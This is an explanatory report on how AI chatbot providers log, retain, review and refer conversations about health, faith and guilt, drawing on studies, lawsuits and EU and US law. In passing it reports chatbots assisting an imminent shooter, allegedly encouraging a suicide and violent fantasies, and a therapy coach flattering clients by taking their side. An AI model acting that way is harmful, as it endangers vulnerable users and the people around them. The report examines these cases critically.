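# Oversight Logs and Privacy in AI Conversations about Belief and Conscience

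## What is recorded when someone confides in a chatbot

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude run on their providers' computers, and the providers keep records of what people type. Hundreds of millions of people use these services, and some write about illness, faith, guilt or despair. A conversation log is the stored text of a user's messages and the model's replies, with details such as account, time and device. Providers keep these logs to show users their own history and to train new models, among other uses. They also keep them so that people or programs can check how a model behaved or whether someone is in danger, which is called oversight logging.

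Without records of conversations, a provider may never learn that its model encouraged a suicidal user, but if it keeps them all, employees, hackers, courts or police might one day read what users confided. Much of what is in these records is special-category data, the personal data to which Article 9 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives extra protection, including data about health and data revealing religious or philosophical beliefs. The dispute is over what providers should keep, who may read it, and how long the retention period (the time before a provider deletes a record) should be.

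### An invented conversation

This case is invented, and later sections return to it. Marta is 41 and lives in a small town in the European Union. At ten past two one night, she opens a general-purpose chatbot on her phone and writes that she no longer believes in God, though she still goes to Mass every Sunday and has told nobody. She also writes that nine years ago, as treasurer of her parish, she took 900 euros from the collection and covered the gap in the accounts. She has not slept properly for weeks. Near the end of the long message, she adds that she has thought about suicide.

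The chatbot's sympathetic reply includes a helpline number, a suggestion that Marta see a doctor about her insomnia, and a question about how long her doubts have lasted. She keeps writing for forty minutes, and deletes the conversation eleven days later.

### The path of the record

The provider receives more than the text of her first message. If she is using ChatGPT, then under OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) the company collects her name, contact details and date of birth with the account, and her internet address, device identifiers, approximate location and the date and time with each visit. OpenAI can therefore link the confession to her name, her phone and roughly her town. The text also helps identify her, since a parish rarely has many treasurers in one year. The same log contains the model's replies, which anyone reviewing how well the chatbot handled the mention of suicide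 will need.

A second record may appear while she is still typing. ChatGPT's memory feature saves facts about a user and draws on them in later conversations, so an entry such as "User is questioning her faith" could outlast the conversation in which she wrote it. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users who had obtained their data under the GDPR and donated it to research. The system had created 96% of the entries without a request from the user. As Dash and colleagues describe it, OpenAI's documentation rules out saving sensitive information, such as religion or health, unless the user asks. Yet 7% of the entries held special-category data, and 54% of the participants had at least one such entry.

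Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, found almost the same result in a different population: 95.36% of 7,051 entries, from 766 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, were stored without an explicit request. Both teams detected requests by searching the user's message for words such as "remember" or "store", and Zaman and Hoque also allowed for misspellings. This method misses requests made in other words, so both percentages may be somewhat too high, but only a very large number of missed requests would lower them substantially.

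Both studies describe the older "legacy" version of the memory feature. By September 2026 OpenAI had made a "Memory Summary" the default, and users no longer see specific entries unless they switch back. Zaman and Hoque add that, as far as they know, the files users can export no longer contain the memory entries. If so, outsiders can no longer use the counting method that both teams used.

While Marta writes, a safety classifier, a program that scores conversations for signs of danger or misuse, may also process the exchange. Anthropic runs a small model of this kind on active Claude conversations to detect suicide and self-harm, and a positive result brings up a banner that directs the user to human help. The banner may offer crisis helplines or, as Anthropic explains to users, a digital safety plan for getting through the worst moments. Anthropic designed the trigger to include fiction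 centred on suicide and requests for advice on helping somebody else. A positive score is thus evidence that a conversation touches on suicide, but much weaker evidence that the person typing is at risk. Anyone who later finds the score without the text could easily confuse the two.

A flagged conversation is one that a classifier or a person has marked for closer attention, and what happens next depends on the kind of flag. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, if the company's automated systems flag a chat as violating its Usage Policy, it keeps the text for up to two years and the classification scores for up to seven. Having suicidal thoughts does not violate the policy, so the crisis banner alone should not put Marta's conversation under those longer retention periods. They could apply if a classifier mistook her message for a violation.

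A provider's employees or contractors may also read conversations, a practice called human review. OpenAI says authorised staff and service providers may open user content for four reasons: to investigate abuse or a security incident, to provide support or troubleshoot the product, to handle legal matters, and to improve its models unless the user has opted out. Marta would probably never find out whether anyone had read her words. In a comparison of five chatbot services, Theodore Christakis, a professor of digital law at Grenoble, writes that users typically cannot tell whether a provider has selected a particular conversation for review (*You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, 2026).

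She might even trigger the review herself by tapping the thumbs-up under a reply that comforted her. Christakis found that at OpenAI and at xAI, the maker of Grok, this tap makes the whole conversation available for training even if the user has opted out. Similarly, under Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), if people who have turned off activity saving send feedback, Google also collects the last 24 hours of their chats. It keeps reviewed feedback and the associated conversations for up to three years.

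Whenever someone opens a stored conversation, an access log ought to record who opened it, when and why. Hospitals also call this an audit trail. OpenAI states that it monitors and logs all access to user content. Marta's conversation log contains her loss of faith and the 900 euros, while the access log needs to show only that a certain employee opened a certain file at 10:40 on a Tuesday to answer a support request. The access log is mainly a record about the staff, and it protects Marta only if somebody checks it. Christakis recommends that providers, where feasible, tell users when they escalate a conversation for review, or else give them a log of the categories of access.

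On the eleventh day Marta presses delete. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, the conversation disappears from her account at once, and the company schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days. A file she saved separately stays until she deletes that too, and deleting memories is a separate choice. If she had left model improvement switched on, OpenAI may already hold a de-identified copy, with names and other direct identifiers removed. Deleting the chat does not remove that copy, and she may still be recognisable in it. OpenAI may also keep the original longer for security reasons or under a legal hold, a duty to preserve records for a legal case. It also keeps an audit record of her deletion request so that it can verify that it complied.

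Backups also extend how long data is kept. OpenAI may keep files from business workspaces in backups for up to 30 days after they become inactive. Google stores even temporary Gemini chats with the user's account for 72 hours, partly so they remain available after a system failure.

### Oversight of the model and oversight of the user

A provider can use the log of that night's conversation to check whether the chatbot responded safely when Marta mentioned suicide, or to check whether Marta is in danger or has broken the provider's rules. The first check involves judging the chatbot's replies, and whoever does it rarely needs to know who Marta is. Google, for example, says that reviewers assess whether Gemini's responses were low quality, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones.

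Checks on the user concern Marta herself, though some don't require her name. For example, a crisis banner can appear on her screen without any employee learning who she is. But a provider must know which account to suspend, and it can hardly make a referral (its own decision to pass a conversation to police or emergency services) without some way to find the person. OpenAI reserves the right to share personal data with authorities to protect the safety of its users or the public.

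Providers often use the same conversations both to monitor users and to improve the model. OpenAI lists "monitoring any Content" on its platforms among its measures against fraud, illegal activity and misuse, and it also uses the stored text to improve the model. Google reviews chats to improve its services and to address violations of its terms. A promise such as "we review conversations for safety" is therefore hard to evaluate, because it covers both a reviewer grading an anonymous-looking reply and an investigator checking what a particular account holder has been doing. For conversations like Marta's, Christakis proposes a "sealed mode", a chat setting whose technical design limits how far the provider's staff can read or reuse the conversation.

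### How long providers keep conversations, and who may read them

Christakis collected the published terms of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and the Chinese service DeepSeek as of 23 February 2026. He left out Microsoft Copilot and Meta AI because their makers embed them in larger products with their own data flows. The table starts from his comparison, but its first three rows use the providers' own later pages. The Grok row shows the February terms.

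| Service and date of terms | Saved and deleted chats | Temporary chats | Longer periods | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI, October–November 2026) | Keeps until the user deletes, then removes within 30 days | Up to 30 days | De-identified copies; content under security or legal exceptions | Staff and contractors, for abuse and security cases, support, legal matters, and model improvement unless the user opts out |
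| Gemini (Google, October 2026) | Deletes after 18 months by default; the user can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit | 72 hours | Reviewed chats: up to 3 years, even if the user deletes them | Trained reviewers, including contractors, for quality, safety and rule violations |
| Claude (Anthropic, July 2026) | Removes within 30 days of deletion | Stay out of training | Flagged text: 2 years. Safety scores: 7 years. Feedback: 5 years. De-identified training data: up to 5 years | Few staff for training; also safety and misuse cases |
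| Grok (Christakis, February 2026) | Removes within 30 days of deletion | About 30 days, with legal and safety exceptions | No separate period disclosed for reviewed chats | "Authorized personnel", for improvement, misuse and legal duties |

For DeepSeek, Christakis found neither a clear warning about human review in the interface nor a specified period for reviewed chats.

The main storage periods Christakis recorded in February have not changed at OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, but some details of the wording matter for someone in Marta's position. He contrasts five years of storage for Claude users who allow training with 30 days for those who refuse. Anthropic counts the 30 days from deletion, so a user who refuses training and never deletes anything should not expect her chats to be deleted after a month. Christakis also writes that deleting a conversation overrides the five-year period.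 Anthropic's promise concerns use. It will not train future models on a deleted chat, but the chat remains part of training runs already in progress and of models already trained.

Both Google and Anthropic separate conversations from accounts before some kinds of review. Google does so before it sends chats to outside service providers. According to Anthropic's *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude*, the company removes the link to the user's ID before anyone reviews chats that the user has allowed for training. Neither statement guarantees that every employee who opens a conversation, for whatever reason, will see it without a name. Even without the link to her account, the text would still mention Marta's parish and her old office.

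The scores are the smallest record in the table and have the longest retention period. Christakis calculates that if Anthropic flags a conversation in 2026, the text could persist until 2028 and the scores until 2033. The scores are numbers that indicate why the system flagged the conversation, and the company can use them to see whether a classifier fires more or less often over the years. They contain none of the user's words, but five years after the text is gone, they can still show that her conversation was flagged and for what kind of reason.

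Google has long warned users not to enter confidential information that they would not want a reviewer to see. In March 2026, Christakis singled out this warning as unusually candid. OpenAI now has a similar warning on its help page about consumer data, but someone confiding in a chatbot is unlikely to see it there.

### How often people disclose such things

*Trust No Bot*, a 2024 study by Niloofar Mireshghallah and colleagues that Christakis cites, found personal identifiers and sensitive health details in a substantial proportion of real ChatGPT conversations. The study is now mainly of historical interest because the services and the ways people use them have changed so much.

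Zaman and Hoque provide a much larger and more recent count. Through the crowdworking platform Clickworker they recruited users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, who uploaded their complete ChatGPT histories in February 2026. After excluding people with ten messages or fewer, the researchers had 179,057 conversations from 1,057 users, about two thirds of them men. They removed names and similar details automatically. A language model, Llama 3.3, then processed the users' side of each conversation, assigned it to one of seven categories of health information and scored the privacy risk from 1 to 5. It found personal health information in 38,165 conversations, or 21.31%. (The health and non-health counts add up to 337 more than the total, too few to matter.)

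One conversation in five counts as a health conversation under a wide definition. The largest category is people who mentioned their age, sex or occupation to give context to a health or fitness question, and the second largest covers diet, exercise, sleep habits and supplements. About two thirds of the 38,165 conversations received a risk score of 2, a score reserved for cases without active illness. Roughly 7% of the total scored higher. Marta's conversation would most likely fall under "stigmatized" conditions, which cover mental health, reproductive health, sexually transmitted infections and substance use. This category makes up 8.13% of the health conversations, or about 1.7% of all conversations.

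The median user in the sample had 75 stored conversations, so even a rate of 1.7% would mean about one such conversation per person if everyone disclosed equally often, which they surely do not. The rate could be too high or too low. The researchers told the model to assume that any symptom was the user's own unless the user said otherwise, which inflates the count. But the model also had to pick a single category for each conversation, so one that mentions depression and names a hospital can be counted only under the hospital. Two human coders accepted the model's judgment in 188 of 200 sampled cases. The sample was also limited to people who knew how to export their data and agreed to share it, and those with the most to hide may well have stayed away.

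Health information was more common in the memory entries, appearing in 41.11% of the 7,051. High and extreme risk scores are about equally common in memory entries (3.63%) and conversations (3.62%), which gives little support to Zaman and Hoque's conclusion that memory disproportionately retains high-risk diagnostic details. Stigmatised conditions make up a smaller share of the health-related memories (4.66%) than of the health-related conversations, and the model gave more than half of the health-related memories its lowest score, no risk. Zaman and Hoque are more convincing when they worry that a passing complaint about a cough can turn into a standing fact about the user. In the same way, a bad month in Marta's life could become a description of who she is.

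Disclosures about faith and guilt are harder to count. All seven of Zaman and Hoque's categories concern health. Dash and colleagues found special-category data in 7% of memory entries, but that label covers religious and philosophical belief together with health, political opinions, ethnic origin and other protected matters. Health appears in 61% of the special-category entries, so the other 39% must concern something else on the list. Religion can appear in at most 7% of all memory entries, if the labels are right. GPT-4o, a language model, assigned the labels and agreed with human annotators 74% of the time on average. The rate in the conversations could well be higher, because OpenAI instructs the system not to save information about religion to memory unless the user asks.

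The only proxy for guilt is very loose. Dash and colleagues found psychological information, such as a user's fear of failure in career decisions, in 52% of the memory entries. That category includes emotions, desires, intentions and beliefs of every sort, so it would cover both remorse over a theft and a wish to learn Italian.

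## The case for keeping and reviewing conversations

Most people who argue for keeping conversations like Marta's have dealt with a death, or with somebody who seemed close to causing one. They include safety staff at the providers, clinicians, bereaved families, and specialists who assess threats for schools and police. They want the records for four purposes: to stop imminent harm, to find patterns of harm across many conversations, to reconstruct incidents, and to hold the provider to account in court. Stopping an attack may take only a few days of text, while records can be needed for a lawsuit years later, so an argument that works for one purpose may fail for another.

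### Three cases of violent conversations

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system detected a ChatGPT account whose user had been describing gun violence, and human reviewers examined it. In a letter to the Canadian government, O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, explains that the reviewers had to decide whether the user had broken the rules and whether to refer the account to the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer it, because it saw no "credible and imminent planning". About a dozen employees had debated the question, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Fortune (2026). Some of them wanted to call the police, which the victims' law firm, Edelson, emphasises in *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*.

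The user, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar of Tumbler Ridge in British Columbia, opened a second account, which OpenAI's system for catching returning banned users missed. On 10 February 2026 she killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five pupils and an educator at the local secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI found the second account only after her name became public, and gave it to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. Mother Jones (2026) dates the company's first contact with the police to two days after the attack.

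By the time O'Leary wrote on 26 February, OpenAI had loosened its referral criteria so that a case could qualify even if the user never mentioned a target, a means and a time. She writes that OpenAI would refer the June account under the new criteria if it were discovered today. She also promised Canadian police a direct contact, better detection of returning users and periodic checks of the automated system's thresholds.

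Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the town in April. Families of seven victims sued the same month, and 30 more people who had been at the school sued in September. The new complaints allege that OpenAI's investigators judged the threat credible and recommended warning the police, but that the team responsible for public relations overruled them. OpenAI denies this. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the reporter Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, that the investigators report to him and that public relations played no part. He said the investigators may face "a decision that they'll think about for the rest of their lives".

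Politicians have also pressed for new laws. British Columbia's attorney general asked Ottawa to amend the Criminal Code, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge* (2026). A federal bill, C-34, would impose Canada's first legal obligations on chatbot companies, with penalties of up to 3% of global revenue. A hostile opinion piece, Epoch Times' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, predicts that companies facing such penalties and unclear duties will report far more conversations to the police than they need to. That worry seems fair, since the company would face the bill's penalties but the user would bear the harm of a mistaken report.

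In an earlier case, in April 2025, a gunman killed two people and injured six at Florida State University in Tallahassee. A local television station, WCTV, later obtained the accused man's ChatGPT logs from a state attorney's office. According to Mother Jones, the logs included suicidal thoughts, questions about what happens in court to school shooters, and a question about when the student union was busiest. Three minutes before the shooting began, he asked how to take the safety off a shotgun. ChatGPT explained how and offered to tailor the answer to a different model of gun.

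OpenAI says it identified the account after learning of the attack in late April 2025 and gave the information to the police. There is no public sign that its systems had flagged the user earlier. Florida's attorney general opened an investigation a year later, after the logs became public, and by September 2026 was conducting a criminal investigation of the company over the shooting. The state has also sued OpenAI, alleging that it marketed ChatGPT as safe without warning users of its dangers.

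In Strasbourg, the provider's alert led to an arrest. Particle.news' *FBI Flag of ChatGPT Threat Leads to RAID Arrest in Strasbourg* reports that a 37-year-old man asked ChatGPT how to get a gun to kill an agent of the CIA, Mossad or France's DGSI. The FBI alerted the French authorities through Pharos, their portal for reporting illegal online content, and the elite police unit RAID arrested him on 3 April 2026. Officers searched his home and found no weapon. Prosecutors dropped the case because he had only asked an AI questions. He had a psychiatric history and was involuntarily hospitalized after his release from custody.

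Particle.news reports that the FBI detected the exchange, but Christakis lists Strasbourg among the cases in which a provider went to the police. His account is more likely, because normally only the company can see what people type into a chatbot. Nobody has reported any change in OpenAI's criteria because of the case.

### Whether a longer retention period would have helped

OpenAI's staff had seen the conversations eight months before the shooting in Tumbler Ridge and disagreed about what to do, so a longer retention period would not have prevented it. A different decision might have saved eight lives, though nobody can be confident of that. A report to police would have been one more warning about someone they already knew. They had gone to Van Rootselaar's home in 2023 after she started a fire, and at one point had confiscated guns there and later returned them (she used other guns in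 the attack).

An old record could have mattered if OpenAI still had the June conversations when it revised its criteria, because a reviewer could have reread the conversations under the new criteria. The revision came "several months" before O'Leary's letter, so probably before the attack. The letter does not mention a second review. Anthropic's two-year retention period for conversations that break its rules would leave time for one. This is a good argument for keeping the few cases that reviewers found hard to decide, but not for keeping the millions of conversations that no one flagged.

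At Florida State, no reviewer could have acted in the last three minutes. Any chance to intervene came with the earlier questions, and it depended on software connecting the user's suicidal thoughts with the interest in school shooters and the busiest hour at the student union. The existing retention period was long enough for software to make that connection and for prosecutors to obtain the log afterwards. In Strasbourg, OpenAI needed the text only until it had passed on the alert.

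The clearest success for referral is a case from March 2026. Darren Zhou, a 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida, repeatedly told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. He had noted the places she often went and described waiting for her in the car park of a sports facility, shooting her if she rejected him and then killing himself (박, 2026, *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*). OpenAI reviewed the conversations and told the FBI, which passed the case to local investigators. Zhou pleaded guilty on 13 August (Leduc, 2026, *Un internaute condamné après avoir été dénoncé au FBI par ChatGPT*), and a court gave him eight years' probation with two years of electronic monitoring. He had told the chatbot that he had bought a rifle, a pistol and a shotgun, but his lawyer later said he owned no guns. It is therefore uncertain whether he would have attacked her,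 but almost any rule would justify calling the police about a plan that specific.

Anthropic also makes referrals to the police. In October 2026, sheriff's deputies in Florida arrested a woman over threatening messages to Claude. *Elle pensait pouvoir tout dire à son IA mais finit en prison* (Journal du Net, 2026) reports that software detected the messages and an employee read them before the company alerted the police. The sheriff said she had been using the chatbot as a diary, according to Nacer's *Anthropic signale une menace à Claude, une femme arrêtée* (2026). In December, South Korean police raided a man's home over threats against Anthropic, as Euronews reported in *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (2026).

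Stopping an attack, then, depends on how quickly a provider reads a flagged conversation and how well it judges the content, but the provider must first be able to read it. Mother Jones points to ChatGPT's business accounts, which have more than nine million users and whose terms largely keep OpenAI from looking at the content. A threat assessor told the magazine about half a dozen recent cases involving chatbots, most of them concerning possible violence at work. If someone who might commit such violence were using an employer's account, probably nobody at the provider would notice.

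### Finding patterns of harm

Some harms are hard to see in a single message. A chatbot may agree with a user a little too readily forty times, or go along with a delusion as it grows over several weeks. Andrea Ringrose, a threat assessor in Vancouver, uses the term "facilitated fixation" for what she sees in violent cases, where a vulnerable person looks for validation and the chatbot supplies it together with a plan. Clinicians who want access to whole conversations are mostly concerned about this gradual kind of harm.

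*Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, September 2026) gives the best description of how such review works in practice. Grow Therapy, an American company that connects patients with therapists, offers its clients an AI coach to use between sessions. The coach held 352,649 conversations over ten months. Scult and colleagues describe three layers of monitoring. They reject having a clinician approve every reply, because research on vigilance has found that even motivated people struggle to watch for rare events for more than half an hour.

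The first layer comes before any client uses the coach. Psychologists write its instructions, which forbid it to diagnose, recommend medication or handle a crisis. The company then tests it on simulated conversations. In one, a client asks for help with anxiety and only gradually reveals that she is taking extra doses of her medication.

In the second layer, a separate language model checks each message the client sends while the coach's own model prepares the reply. At lower levels of concern, the coach asks how the client is and suggests sources of support. If the client expresses active suicidal thoughts, the system pauses the conversation, shows a crisis line and notifies the client's own therapist, who decides whether to restore access. Only that therapist and designated quality staff may read individual conversations.

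The third layer checks for faults in the coach. Another model scores every conversation for qualities such as empathy and safety, and psychologists and social workers read a selection. They prioritize safety events, read more of the low-scoring and unusually long conversations, and add a random sample of unflagged ones for comparison.

The reviewers confirmed low quality about four times as often in conversations the software had flagged as in those it had not. They also found two faults that scoring alone had not fixed. The safety model was sending people with panic-like symptoms to crisis resources they did not need, so the company reset the model's thresholds. The coach was siding with clients in quarrels with other people. The reviewers traced this to how much of the earlier conversation the coach could draw on, and the flattery decreased after the company shortened the coach's memory.

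These results are useful, but Scult and colleagues give few numbers to judge them by. "Four times" could mean 4% against 1%, or 80% against 20%. They report that the adjustment reduced unnecessary alarms without missing genuine ones, but publish neither rate. According to the automated scores, clients used more hopeful language by the end of 61.9% of conversations, but the study had no comparison group. Three of the five authors work for Grow Therapy, a fourth advises it, and the fifth collaborates with it on research.

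The setting also matters. A Grow Therapy client already has a therapist, who receives the alarm. Marta has no therapist, so a provider that wanted a human to respond to her would have to choose between a stranger on its own staff and the emergency services.

Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, provide the best evidence that the whole conversation matters. With three mental health support workers, they wrote nine scenarios in which a user doing everyday tasks reveals in passing five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. The same signs appeared either together in one message or scattered over 21 turns. Four of the six models (Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V4, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5) responded as the support workers thought they should in 26–59% of conversations when the signs came together, but in only 3–6% when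 they were scattered. Two Claude models did much better, at 68–97% when the signs came together and 59–87% when they were scattered. A reviewer who read only the message that triggered an alert would probably miss the scattered signs too.

Peart and colleagues also mention a British analysis of official reviews of domestic homicides. In six of the reviews, practitioners said they might have judged the risk differently if they had considered earlier risk assessments together. In some cases the police had assessed each incident on its own. This is a strong reason to keep records for longer, because someone who can see only the past week can't see risk that builds up over months. The argument is strongest where a professional already knows the person and can act on the pattern, and weaker for a provider whose staff know only what the user has typed.

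Testers can also find many patterns without reading anyone's private logs. Peart and colleagues used only scripted users. The Mother Jones reporter typed his own questions about keeping a rifle from jamming, said that he planned to practise "shooting a lot of things in a short amount of time", and received detailed tips and encouragement. But tests like these find only the faults that somebody has thought to look for. Grow Therapy's psychologists based their test cases on patterns in real conversations, and reviewers discovered the problem with panic by reading real conversations. A later section considers whether a provider can learn as much from aggregate statistics.

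### Reconstructing a death and suing over it

After a death, investigators prize the log because it may be the only account of what the chatbot told the person. Levenson (2026), in *Comment les conversations ChatGPT sont devenues une «mine d'or» de preuves*, quotes the lawyer and security expert Ilia Kolochenko, who calls conversations with chatbots "a treasure trove" for the police because suspects ask very direct questions and believe nobody will see the conversations.

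The best-known suicide case is *Raine v. OpenAI*. In August 2025 the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI in California for wrongful death, after his father had found months of conversations with ChatGPT on his phone. In their complaint, they count 1,275 mentions of suicide by ChatGPT in that log, six times as many as by Adam, and allege that OpenAI's own software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. OpenAI used the same log to answer that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The log lets the parties argue about what the replies meant and whether they contributed to his death, rather than leaving a court to choose between the family's suspicion and the company's assurance.

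The Raines found the conversations on Adam's phone, where they survived because he had not deleted them. The phone held no record of whether any employee had seen the flags or what the company did about them. A court would need the provider's safety scores and access logs, as well as the text, to find that out.

In March 2026 another family sued Google over the death of a Florida man. Their complaint alleges that Gemini exploited his emotional attachment to it and sent him on delusional missions, including an armed one near Miami International Airport, then encouraged his suicide by setting a countdown clock. Google responded that its safeguards generally perform well but that AI models are not perfect. The claim again centers on exactly what Gemini said and when, which can be established only from a record of the conversations.

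By September 2026, Bond had counted more than 30 earlier lawsuits over suicides, shootings and other harms involving chatbots, most of them against OpenAI. Using logs as evidence in such cases does require long retention. A bereaved family may take months to discover that a chatbot was involved, and a provider that deletes everything after 30 days may by then have destroyed the evidence against itself. A legal hold prevents deletion only once someone has foreseen a case. However, most of the conversations a provider holds will never be needed as evidence.

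Keeping the record also does little for accountability if the provider alone decides who sees it. In February 2026, British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked OpenAI for its policies and for details of Van Rootselaar's interactions with ChatGPT. According to *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (The Canadian Press, 2026), the company did not comply, the commissioner ordered it in September to produce the material, and OpenAI challenged the order in court. In November, *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) described new allegations that ChatGPT had advised Van Rootselaar on 3D-printed weapon accessories and joined in violent fantasies in the months before the attack. The public learned of these allegations from the press, nine months after the attack killed eight people. Tim Marple, a former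 member of OpenAI's investigations team, told Bond that only the people who make money from these systems get to examine how their safety works.

### Legal duties to keep records

The EU's AI Act requires logs for "high-risk" AI systems, which do not normally include a general chatbot such as Marta's. Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how it works. Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system in their work.

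A system is high-risk if it is intended for a listed purpose, such as hiring, grading exams, assessing credit or policing, or if it is one of certain regulated products or a safety component of one. A chatbot does not become high-risk just because people confess to it. One sold for diagnosing or treating depression could fall under the rules for medical devices and become high-risk that way. Even then, Article 12 requires a record of events, and a log showing the time, the model version and the fact that a safety alert fired might well satisfy it without including any of the conversation.

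These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In June, the EU's member states gave final approval to amendments that delay them until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). EUbusiness also describes a new mechanism for limiting the AI Act where other laws, such as the one on medical devices, already have similar requirements.

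Article 55 of the Act is more relevant to ChatGPT. Since August 2025, it has required companies that make the most capable general-purpose models to track, document and report serious incidents. This gives them a reason to preserve the log of a conversation that ended in a death, but not everyone else's logs.

California and New York both regulate companion chatbots, which can serve as a friend or partner. California's law, SB 243, requires operators to have a protocol for suicidal thoughts and self-harm, including referral to crisis services. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many of these referrals they made, without including personal information about users. Since November 2025, New York has required operators to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts. Lawyers at Baker McKenzie consider New York's definition of a companion narrower than California's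 because it depends on specific design features. Peart and colleagues object that both laws cover only explicit expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and overlook distress that emerges gradually.

The other laws apply to developers of the most advanced models. California's SB 53 requires them to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, and New York's RAISE Act will allow 72 hours when it takes effect on 1 January 2027. These incidents include a catastrophe caused by a model, or a death after someone steals a model's underlying data. One user's suicide would not normally qualify. These American laws require companies to detect, count and report certain things, but none requires a provider to keep every conversation.

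### False alarms

Michael German, a former FBI agent who now campaigns for civil liberties, told Mother Jones that monitoring of this kind "produces lots of false alarms". Even an accurate classifier can do this when real threats are rare. Suppose that ten conversations in a million contain a real threat, and that a classifier catches 99% of threats and wrongly flags 0.1% of other conversations. For every million conversations, it will raise about 10 true alarms (0.99 × 10) and 1,000 false ones (0.001 × 999,990), so about 99% of its alarms will be false.

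Detecting more of the true cases would hardly help, because the classifier misses at most a tenth of a case per million conversations. Cutting the rate of wrong flags from 0.1% to 0.01% would remove 900 false alarms. Human review would also help. If reviewers dismissed 95% of the false alarms and none of the true ones, the provider would refer 60 people to the police, 50 of them harmless. These numbers are invented, but OpenAI says that ChatGPT handles more than 2.5 billion queries a day. At ten queries per conversation, the same classifier would raise 250,000 false alarms daily.

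The result depends heavily on how common the danger is. OpenAI estimates, in a figure that Peart and colleagues cite, that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. That is 1,500 people in a million. With the same error rates, most alarms would be right:

| What the classifier looks for | Real cases per million | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
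|---|---|---|---|---|
| A planned attack (conversations) | 10 | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| Explicit suicidal planning or intent (weekly users) | 1,500 | 1,485 | 999 | 60% |

An error also does less harm if the only response is to show a helpline number. A false alarm might annoy Marta for a moment, whereas the man in Strasbourg had armed police at his door. OpenAI made a similar distinction in August 2025, when it announced that, out of respect for users' privacy, it was not referring self-harm cases to the police.

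Real error rates are probably worse than 99% and 0.1%, even for professionals who meet the person. Peart and colleagues cite a study of 1,538 people who died by suicide within a year of contact with mental health services. At the last contact, staff had judged 88% of them to be at low or no immediate risk. Christakis finds that the criteria, volumes and error rates of the providers' police referrals are almost entirely out of public view.

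Conversations about faith and guilt are likely to produce more mistakes than most. A devout person may write that she is ready to go home to God, or that she must die to herself, without any thought of suicide. Someone who says that God spoke to him last night may be describing prayer or the onset of psychosis, and a Muslim may use the word jihad for a struggle against his own temper. "I can't live with what I did" could mean that Marta wants to pay back the 900 euros, but she has also mentioned suicide, and a classifier that treated the phrase as ordinary remorse might miss a real danger.

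No provider appears to have published error rates for religious language. The nearest measurement, which Peart and colleagues cite, tested other cultural cues in simulated conversations. Users mentioned buying charcoal or planning a visit to Aokigahara, a Japanese forest known for suicides. GPT-5 recognized the suicide risk in 41.7% of its responses and the older GPT-4o in 8.3%. Both models are now out of date, but the results show that software can miss a cultural signal as well as overreact to one.

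To measure such errors, someone has to read a sample of the conversations, including some that the classifier did not flag. Grow Therapy's reviewers, for example, read a random sample of unflagged conversations. A provider that wanted to know how often its software mistakes penitence for danger would have to do the same, and its staff would read the confessions of some people who were in no danger.

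## The case for confidentiality in matters of belief and conscience

A reviewer who opens Marta's conversation to grade the chatbot's reply about suicide also learns that she has stopped believing in God. Some human rights lawyers and privacy scholars object to this even if the reviewer is discreet and the company never suffers a breach. They argue that people's thoughts about God, guilt and how to live need more protection than their addresses or shopping histories, because people can work out such questions honestly only when nobody is watching. The argument is partly legal and partly a claim about behaviour that researchers can test.

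### Freedom of thought

Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR), a 1966 treaty that binds most of the world's states, gives everyone freedom of thought, conscience and religion. States may restrict how people manifest a belief, for example in worship or teaching, if the law provides for it and public safety, health or other people's rights require it. They may not restrict the inner freedom to hold a belief, which lawyers call the *forum internum*, for any reason. Article 9 of the European Convention on Human Rights likewise allows limits only on manifesting a belief.

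The UN Human Rights Committee, which interprets the ICCPR, wrote in 1993 that no one can be compelled to reveal their thoughts or their adherence to a religion. The European Court of Human Rights applied a similar rule in *Alexandridis v. Greece* (2008), finding a violation of Article 9 because a lawyer could avoid a religious oath of office only by disclosing that he was not an Orthodox Christian. In a 2021 report to the UN General Assembly, Ahmed Shaheed, then the special rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, described four elements of freedom of thought: people need not reveal their thoughts, nobody may punish them for their thoughts, nobody may alter their thoughts by illegitimate means, and states should create conditions in which people can think freely.

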